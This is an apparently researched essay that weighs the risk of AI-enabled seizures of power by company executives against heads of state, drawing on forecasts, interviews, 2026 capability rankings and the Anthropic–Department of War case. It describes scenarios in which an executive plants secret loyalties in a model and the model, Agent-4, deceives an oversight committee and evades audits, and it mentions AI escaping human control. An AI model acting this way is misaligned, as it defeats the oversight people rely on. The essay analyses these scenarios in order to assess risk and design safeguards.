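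Kastner adds that the actor could instead be the American or Chinese head of state, or a small group, but the only figures are for a lone chief executive. Kastner says the probability would be larger if it included groups, but doesn't say by how much, and is unsure whether a group is more likely to succeed than one person. A group would have more access to the company's systems and leave fewer colleagues to report it, but powerful AI might make human allies unnecessary. Without a figure for a head of state, readers can't tell from the range whether the team thinks a president is more or less likely than an executive to become a dictator.

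The only condition Kastner states for the range is that AI systems don't take over. The four assumptions explain the story, but they don't all have to be true for the range to apply. Someone who thinks only one chief executive in ten would ever want to be a dictator shouldn't divide the range by ten, because the team members have presumably already allowed for that.

Multiplying the range by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover removes that condition. If AI takeover has a 20% chance, multiplying by 0.8 turns the range of 2% to 20% into 1.6% to 16%. If it has a 50% chance, the range becomes 1% to 10%. A more careful conversion would multiply each team member's guess by that person's own estimate of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, since people who disagree about the risk from chief executives may also disagree about the risk of AI takeover.

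This calculation leaves out cases where a chief executive seizes power and later loses it to his own AI, because those cases count as AI takeovers. It also holds the original guesses fixed, though they may change. If a government-led slowdown cut the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 10%, the same calculation would raise the range for chief executives to between 1.8% and 18%. But Kastner expects such a slowdown to make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, so the original guesses would have to be lowered.

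On the discussion site LessWrong, readers of Forethought's report raised a related problem. If a human takeover becomes more likely, some other outcome must become less likely, and they debated whether that would be AI takeover or a future in which nobody takes over.

### Davidson's 10%

When Wiblin asked Davidson for a number in the 80,000 Hours interview of April 2025, Davidson said that any figure would be made up. But he wasn't confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%. Wiblin put it "a fair bit higher" than that. They agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised either way.

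In a July 2025 interview with Gus Docker for the Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments*, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. He said his estimate would be about 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. Both figures come from the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which republished the conversation.

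AI accounts for most of the risk in these estimates. The 2% presumably concerns mainly politicians, since the political trends that worry Davidson include presidents gathering more power. He doesn't divide the rest of the risk between presidents and company executives, but he named both as key threats and said that companies were unconstrained and the executive branch was poorly constrained.

Docker also asked about the next five years. Davidson found this much harder and gave no number, though he wouldn't rule out a coup. He imagined that AI research might be automated within three years and a few people might control superintelligent AI a year later. Robot soldiers or the capture of the government could follow a year after that. He thought this timeline was possible only because AI might speed up its own development, since AI was much better at coding than at controlling robots.

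Davidson told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that he expects the world to pass through a dangerous period and possibly come out much safer, if the AI systems in wide use by then protect the balance of power. Dividing the 30-year figure of 10% evenly, which gives a little under 2% for each five-year period, would therefore be a mistake.

In August, Davidson gave Filan the same 10% estimate for the United States, this time without a deadline. He called it "very made up" and said it was also roughly his probability of AI takeover. When Filan asked how he had arrived at it, Davidson said it was fairly likely that a very small number of companies would build superintelligent AI and that their chief executives would use it to gain at least some extra influence. He was more doubtful that an executive would go as far as creating a secret loyalty before anyone had introduced checks to prevent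 it. He also doubted that the plan would work technically.

Davidson suggested treating these as two steps with a 40% chance each. Multiplying them gives 16%, which falls to about 10% if the earlier developments together have a chance of a little over 60%. Both 40% steps are about a company, but Davidson noticed as he talked that the president offered another route, and said that perhaps he should add the two and give a higher number. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%. Davidson didn't do this calculation, and he gave no separate probability for either route.

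Davidson's remarks aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's range. They cover coups by presidents, executives and small groups in the United States, whereas the range covers only chief executives and may concern the world. Davidson also didn't say that his 10% assumed no AI takeover. It is unclear whether his April remark did, because Wiblin had opened the conversation by assuming that people had largely solved alignment, and neither of them said whether that assumption still applied when they discussed probabilities.

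Converting the figures wouldn't solve the problem. If coups and AI takeovers each have a 10% chance and never occur together, the chance of a coup given no AI takeover is 10% divided by 90%, or about 11%. That is within the 2% to 20% range, but it's still the probability of a different event. Kastner also draws on Forethought, so the two sources aren't independent.

### Forecasts and expert surveys

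Estimates for the state-led route are harder to find. The closest comes from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia are the only two now. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same.

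The answers changed when the institute asked about a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight countries would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian governments argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

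A 25% chance that two or more of eight countries will become authoritarian implies an average chance of at least 6.25% per country. The expected number of countries that become authoritarian is at least 0.5 (25% of two), and dividing that by eight gives 6.25%. The average could be much higher, because the 25% excludes cases in which only one country becomes authoritarian. The United States might also be far from the average, so this calculation doesn't provide a US estimate to compare with Davidson's.

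The question also covers the outcome regardless of who caused it. If a chief executive secretly controlled the American government, the United States might join the list of authoritarian countries, though it might not if the executive kept elections and courts running. The forecasters' reasons suggest they mostly had governments in mind, but their number isn't strictly an estimate for the state-led route.

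On the forecasting site Metaculus, the user will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The combined forecast was 10% when 55 people had answered, with a range of 5% to 26%. By late 2025, with 59 forecasters, it had fallen to 6%.

This event is close to what Davidson calls self-built hard power, but a company could become a military power without seizing a country. The East India Company, for example, became one but never overthrew the British government. A chief executive with secret loyalties in the national army might also take over a country even if his company owned no weapons.

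Other forecasts concern state power over companies. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed a 20% chance that the government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029, based on forecasts from 82 people. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Neither event would itself be an illegitimate seizure of power, though state control of a project could lead to one, as it does in the story of Dr Nathan Reeves.

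*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged "power centralization" to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. This figure is especially easy to misread as a much higher risk of a coup than Davidson's 10% over 30 years.

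The experts, however, were considering a much broader risk than a seizure of power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralisation as a concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially the owners of powerful AI, that makes society less equal. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm as large as the collapse of democratic norms. Under these definitions, companies could cause a catastrophe without anyone taking over a government.

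The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR surveyed 350 experts about AI's future* describes another survey, which found widespread concern about both companies and states. The respondents' main worries included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. These answers can't be turned into probabilities, because people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely.

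None of these sources gives a probability for the foreign route, not even Amodei, who gives foreign domination the most attention. Davidson described to Docker how a far more advanced United States could use this route against India, by selling it AI systems that were secretly loyal to American interests or by giving some Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI.

| Source | Probability | Event | Deadline or condition | Actors covered |
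|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kastner | 2% to 20% | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | No deadline; no AI takeover | Chief executives |
| 80,000 Hours | Davidson not confident it is below 1%; Wiblin "a fair bit higher" | A tiny group seizes the United States | No deadline | Any small group |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 10%, or about 2% ignoring AI | A coup in the United States | 30 years | Executives and officials |
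| Filan | 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | No deadline | Executives and officials |
| Forecasting Research Institute | About 25% | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian | By 2040; rapid AI progress | Anyone, but mainly governments |
| will_aldred | 10%, later 6% | An AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | Companies |
| Metaculus | 20% | The US government takes control of an AI company or project | Before 2029 | The US government, acting lawfully or not |
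| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 10% | Power centralisation causes a catastrophe | 2025 to 2030; some safeguards | Anyone |

No source in the table estimates the same event for two different routes, so these figures can't support a numerical ranking. For example, the 25% for democracies and the 2% to 20% for chief executives don't show that states are the greater danger. The 25% is conditional on rapid AI progress and counts a failure in any of eight countries, while the 2% to 20% is conditional on no AI takeover and counts only one person becoming dictator. For a useful comparison, the same people would need to estimate the chance that a chief executive will seize a particular country by a particular date, and separately the chance that a head of state will.

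### What the guesses rest on

The estimates for coups are personal judgements about a chain of events that has never happened, and they depend heavily on the probability given to each step. Multiplying the chances of Davidson's two doubtful steps would give 4% if each were 20% likely, and 36% if each were 60% likely. Few people could say with much confidence which figure is closer to the truth, and even within the AI Futures Project's team, whose members work closely together, estimates differ by a factor of ten.

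Davidson's and Kastner's figures are also from 2025, so anyone whose low estimate then depended on slow progress inside AI companies should probably raise it now.

Any estimate based on past coups depends almost entirely on which countries are counted. About 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. If the world had about 150 countries on average in that period, a typical country's chance of a successful coup was a little over 2% a year, or nearly 50% over 30 years. That is plainly far too high for the United States, but counting only mature democracies would give a figure close to zero.

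Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that those 200 successes came from about 400 attempts. A success rate of about half is weak evidence about an AI-enabled coup, because people attempt coups mainly when they think they have a chance. The historical safety of mature democracies may also be weak evidence if plotters no longer need soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part.

Records of democratic decline are more useful, since a president who uses AI to remove checks and balances would speed up a familiar process. But the frequency of decline depends on how researchers define it. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, including the United States and Britain. Democracy Without Borders reports that the institute counted 44 such countries, with 41% of the world's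 population.

Falling all the way to authoritarian rule is much rarer. The Forecasting Research Institute's question uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. According to Democracy Without Borders, only seven countries changed category in 2025, and five of them became more democratic. Angola became authoritarian, but full democracies remained very stable. A forecaster would expect few democracies to collapse based on this index, but a lot of backsliding based on V-Dem's count.

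Company insiders have no comparable record of seizing power, so a forecaster who relied only on history would rate presidents as much more likely than executives to do so. The main reason is that presidents have had armies and public office for centuries, while executives have never had the technology that is supposed to substitute for those advantages.

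## How far one developer can pull ahead

An executive could have that kind of technology only if his company got it before the government and competitors did, or had a much better version. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far one company leads the others. If several companies have roughly equal capabilities, outside auditors have a better chance of finding secret loyalties, and a government threatened by one company could turn to another for help.

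It also matters how many people inside the leading company control its best systems. A company could be years ahead and still be a poor base for a coup if hundreds of employees used its best models every day and could see what their colleagues were doing with them.

### How much each analysis depends on a lead

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if a single project develops all frontier AI. But it still considers the risk serious if several companies have similar capabilities, because executives or senior officials could exploit their positions. It doesn't say how much of that risk comes from each group. Hadshar argues that a president could seize power without a large technological lead, which suggests that more of it would come from heads of state.

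In Kastner's story, the leading developer is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, which is a commanding lead because the story takes place during an intelligence explosion. Kastner says that one group would find it harder to act against the government and civil society if several teams stayed nearly level. The developer's chief executive also uses his lead to extend it. His AI helps persuade the government to merge American computing power into a single project, ostensibly to stay ahead of China, and his rivals' datacentres end up running his system.

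Amodei's ranking is based mainly on state powers, so it depends less on the gap between companies. Still, if one company had an enormous lead, ranking it fourth would be hard to justify.

### Why the number of developers might shrink

Forethought's simplest reason is cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says datacentres could cost hundreds of billions. Frontier AI also has many features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one big supplier can undercut everyone else. Building a model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer costs very little.

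The first developer to automate research might also pull away from the rest. It could then protect its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

Finally, a government might merge the developers into one project to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and rival states. Forethought thinks this could give the project a lead of many years, though it would transfer power from companies to the government.

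By April 2025, when Forethought published its report, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three companies took the top three places in a broader ranking in November 2026. Rising costs may have kept newcomers out, but they hadn't yet caused any of the three to fall behind.

### Leads in 2026

The broader ranking comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines many tests of AI models into one index. In June it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model. This lead didn't last, though it was the clearest the company reported during the year.

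| Month in 2026 | First place | Nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Nearly 5 points behind |
| July | Anthropic | OpenAI within 1 point; the Chinese developer Moonshot within 3 |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at 53 | Meta at 48 |
| November | Anthropic | OpenAI second; Google third at 61 |

By mid-July, Artificial Analysis found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to Fable 5 at roughly a third of its cost per task. Those are costs to the user, so they don't refute Forethought's point about the cost of training. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run, so a leading developer can't have exclusive access to capabilities close to Kimi K3's.

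Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that in November Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, scored 59 as a coding agent, against 58 for Anthropic's two best models. The leaders were therefore nearly tied at coding, the kind of work that matters most for automated research.

In September, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 53, so OpenAI had gained six points in about two months. At that pace, Anthropic's five-point lead in June was roughly equivalent to a lead of less than two months, which is below Kastner's range of three to six months.

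The conversion is crude. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within a point of each other in July and three points apart in September, after Artificial Analysis had changed some of its tests. A bigger problem is that the index covers publicly available models. A company planning anything illicit would use its best internal model, which nobody outside the company can include in a public ranking.

### Whether automated research widens the lead

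The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusual access to internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

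Faster progress widens the gap in capability between the leader and a rival if the rival stays the same number of months behind. But if the rival is a fixed amount of progress behind and both companies double their speed, the rival will reach the leader's present level in half the time. Forethought's argument therefore depends on the leader speeding up first and staying faster for long enough that its rivals can't copy what it is doing.

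Recent history looks more like copying, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024. In a comment on METR's findings, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, when it caught up and took the lead. Each company has therefore sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from the same improvement in training, adopted later, and that automated research may have had little to do with it.

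Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't, but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If nostalgebraist is right, a company gains a lead by adopting a method early and loses it when the others adopt the method too, whereas if METR is right, the leader's advantage could start to compound.

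OpenAI's own data show a much sharper change. In November, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

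*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no matching break in the trend. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times faster.

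*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the steep fall that doesn't involve automated research. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up to where it should have been, and the fall should level off. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation.

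We also can't use loss to determine which developer is ahead. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. Mowshowitz warns that scores from different model families are hard to compare, because developers split text into units differently and train on different data. The curves are better for comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones.

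Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leader had to wait, its rivals would have time to catch up. That would make the insider route less likely as a side effect, provided every serious competitor joined and the limits covered internal models.

On balance, the 2026 evidence makes a rapid intelligence explosion more plausible than it was when Forethought wrote, but it gives little sign that one company is pulling ahead of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to be speeding up. I put only moderate weight on this, because companies might look closely matched until shortly before one pulled far ahead.

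### Fewer people in control

Forethought also expects fewer people to hold control within each company as companies restrict access and automate research. The leaders who keep their access could also allocate more computing power to their own projects.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. The share of work that Claude leads is different from the share of researchers the company could do without. A researcher who supervises ten AI projects needs at least as much access as one who used to run a single project by hand, and may be just as likely to notice something odd.

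Companies still seem to need human judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train them to choose promising research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

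As long as that remains true, a chief executive can't dismiss all his researchers, but he might not have to. In Kastner's story, the company's AI, Agent-3, already runs most of the research, while human staff still oversee security and alignment. The chief executive's main advantage is a private copy of the model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of his conversations. He also has far more administrative permissions than he needs. Even with heavily automated research, a company could prevent this by giving leaders only the access they need for their work and requiring several people to approve anything sensitive.

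Outsiders would struggle to find out whether a company had pulled ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them. Anthropic's explanation is believable, because the same competition that keeps leads small also gives companies a good reason to hide what they have.

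### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best-known case of restricted access so far is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced less than a year after Forethought's report. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. At first only the company's staff and a few customers could use it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic then gave access for defensive work to organisations that run or protect important software, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

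Two forum posts described this as a step towards Forethought's scenario. One argued that Mythos reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country's digital systems at a critical moment. Its author welcomed Glasswing as a precedent but worried that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves, and thought plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate whichever company had the best model. The other post described Glasswing itself as a case of exclusive access, and criticised Forethought for offering no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of capability.

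That complaint is fair, because a cautious company and a power-hungry one would both keep such a model from the public. The restriction is therefore almost no evidence about what Anthropic's leaders want. Sharing the model with Google, a direct competitor, is slight evidence against hoarding.

Mythos also falls well short of the scenario Forethought worries about, in which one person or a handful of people have capabilities that nobody else has or even knows about. Anthropic announced Mythos, and many people at several large organisations could use it. Forethought's hacking scenario also requires an army full of autonomous machines for the plotter to take over. Finding flaws in browsers and operating systems is a step towards such a takeover, but a company that can do it doesn't command soldiers or hold office.

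Anthropic gained a kind of power, since it could choose whose systems got protected first. A government might reasonably object to depending on any company for that, especially a foreign one. But American officials could still act. Within days of the announcement, the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called in the chief executives of major banks to discuss the danger.

The exclusivity was also brief. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis called the first public Mythos-class model, although it was unavailable for a time later that month. A lead of a few months might be enough for a plotter during an intelligence explosion, but at the pace of 2026 it mostly gave defenders time to start fixing their software.

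### Weaknesses in cryptography

A second case is harder for outsiders to assess. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and agreed with it what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public.

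This is closer to what Forethought describes than Mythos was. For some time, only a few people knew about a capability that could matter a great deal to national security. The two companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

But two companies made similar discoveries, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in this area. Neither is publishing exactly when it made them, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap was days or months. The government also learned of the weaknesses early, and a president who knows about a capability can ask for it. If anything, the episode gave both officials and the companies an advantage over the public.

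Anthropic and OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Kastner's chief executive avoided safeguards on internal models. Neither company said whether its own senior executives could get around the safeguards it promised.

### What would change the ranking

The insider route would rank higher if one developer stayed ahead of all its rivals for six months or more while AI did most of its research. A lead that grew after rivals had automated their own research would be more worrying, because it would suggest that they couldn't catch up by copying. If first place kept changing hands every few months and open-weight models stayed close behind, an executive would have little that others couldn't soon match. A president with an obedient army would be just as dangerous as before, so heads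 of state would rank higher relative to executives.

Progress in AI's judgement also matters, because once METR's researchers start finding AI-designed evaluations useful, companies will be closer to managing without most of their human researchers. If companies then let fewer people use their best models but leave a few leaders with unmonitored access, the insider route should rank higher, even if several companies are equally advanced. It should rank lower if companies log their leaders' use of AI, require several people to approve changes to important models, and let outside evaluators check that nobody has made exceptions.

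Knowing how long a company uses a model before releasing it would be especially informative. Public rankings are a fair guide to who is ahead if that gap is only a few weeks. But if the gap were a year, and AI did most of the company's research in that time, the company could be far ahead of its rivals in private while looking level with them in every published test. To learn the length of the gap, outsiders would need the company to disclose when it first used each model, or an evaluator with enough access to find out.

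## Whether governments can overrule AI companies

Discovering that a company has pulled ahead in private helps only if someone can act on the information, and in most of these scenarios only a government can. A state that could inspect, direct or take over a developer early enough could probably stop its insiders from seizing power. But the same authority would give the head of state access to the best AI. Stronger state control over developers therefore makes a takeover by insiders less likely and one led by the state more likely, unless someone restrains the state as well.

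If a government takes over an AI company after an executive has made the company's models secretly loyal to him, it could still fail to control them.

### Control that arrives too late

The AI Futures Project has written about both possibilities. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings. In one, misaligned AI systems escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI development before the point of no return, and the company's chief executive becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. Kastner's scenario is set in a similar world, but the chief executive acts before the government does.

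In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive acts because he expects the government to intervene. In July 2027 he foresees that officials will soon realise what his company has built, and that they might nationalise it, regulate it out of existence or misuse AI themselves. Kastner cites the precedent of Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him. In August, as calls for oversight grow, the chief executive orders his AI to corrupt the training of the next model, Agent-4, to make it loyal to him. He puts off deciding whether to use that loyalty.

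The president then creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. The committee removes the chief executive's special access and puts company decisions to a vote, so the state has formally overruled the company. But Agent-4 already serves the chief executive. When some committee members consider taking more power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies are later allowed to audit Agent-4's successor with their own AI, but their AI is too weak to find anything.

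A government that announces its intentions long before it can carry them out might therefore hasten what it wants to prevent. The tamper-proof oversight that Kastner recommends would have to be in place by the time AI systems can conceal their goals and align their successors. Forethought sets a similar deadline, the point at which AI could meaningfully help with a coup. Both deadlines depend on what AI can do, so a government would have to know the capabilities of companies' internal models to tell how long it has left.

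The committee in Kastner's story also makes the avoidable mistake of replacing the managers but keeping the model. A suspicious government could go back to an older model, or retrain from a point before the suspected tampering. That would take months, and in the story nobody will consider giving up the most powerful AI during a tight race with China. The government could still take control in time if it could accept the delay.

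### How a safeguard can move the risk

80,000 Hours' profile warns that oversight of companies could make a seizure of power by officials easier. Suppose a new agency puts inspectors inside every frontier AI developer, with the right to examine internal models and halt work on them. A chief executive could no longer secretly run an unmonitored copy of the best system. But if the agency answers only to the president, the president learns exactly what each model can do and gains a way to pressure each company.

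Inspectors could reduce the risk of a seizure by insiders by more or less than they increase the risk of one by the head of state. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the first risk from 4% to 1% and raise the second from 4% to 5%. If the two never happen together, the total risk falls from 8% to 6%. If the inspectors instead raised the second risk to 8%, the total would rise to 9%. Nobody has good estimates of these effects, but the design of the agency clearly influences them. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. 80,000 Hours suggests writing contracts between developers and governments so that no single actor gets too much influence.

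A company might refuse to let a government use its AI against the public, which would hinder a would-be dictator. But a company that voters didn't choose would then be deciding what the state may do with an important technology.

80,000 Hours also worries that public alarm could lead people to try to take power because they think others are about to. Kastner's chief executive partly fits this description, since he fears, among other things, that the government will misuse AI.

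### A single national project

Centralisation is the fullest form of state control. A government would merge the leading developers into one project, or close all but one of them. The case for doing so rests largely on dangers other than a seizure of power. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, which might make AI takeover less likely, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help design biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts that centralisation could have these benefits, but points out that regulation, international coordination and technical progress could reduce the same risks. It adds that the struggle for such a dominant position might itself make people more reckless.

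Forethought's paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it unclear whether centralisation would help in the race against China or help protect AI from theft. It tentatively opposes a single project because it would concentrate power.

A single project would leave no rival company to audit its AI and no second supplier for the army. It would also put the people who can alter the AI in the same organisation as those who can command the army, so a plotter in either group would face fewer outsiders who could stop them.

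That makes Forethought's advice to coup-proof any single project hard to follow. Protection would have to come from dividing authority inside the project among teams that can check each other's work, with a legislature that can see what all of them are doing. Even the government-led ending of *AI 2027* falls short of this. Kastner calls the extreme concentration of power in its committee less than desirable.

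In that ending and in Kastner's scenario, the president shuts down rival projects with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, the government threatened to use the same law against a real AI company.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both sides agree that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They also agree that the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

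In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions on Claude's use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible.

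Amodei met the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for vendors whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

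Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. But the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

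Hegseth relied on two supply chain laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which disagreed. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes one of the laws as rarely used and notes that the department could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit | Refuses to suspend one designation while it considers the case |
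| 27 August | District court in California | Strikes down the other designation, along with the wider bans, as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit | Upholds the first designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had back-door access to systems already in use. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority accepted a different concern, that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",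 as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Neither court forced the department to keep Anthropic as a supplier. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department intended to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

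### State power or company leverage?

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how concentration of power through AI will happen. They don't say whether the danger is the government or the company, and people could reasonably see it as either.

There is plenty of evidence of state power. Within days of Anthropic's refusal over two contract terms, the US government had cut the company off from federal work and threatened its business with everyone who sells to the military. Anthropic says being designated a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars. In its request for a rehearing, it argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology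 trade association CCIA, similarly warns that more kinds of conduct may now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors can't be sure which.

The two restrictions also covered autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which a head of state would want if he were trying to make himself impossible to remove. Amodei's January essay lists both among its four tools of AI-enabled autocracy, and the government included that essay in its official record of the reasons for its decision. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers is perhaps the most worrying detail, because if competitors will accept terms that one company rejects, a refusal seriously harms that company and may barely slow the government down.

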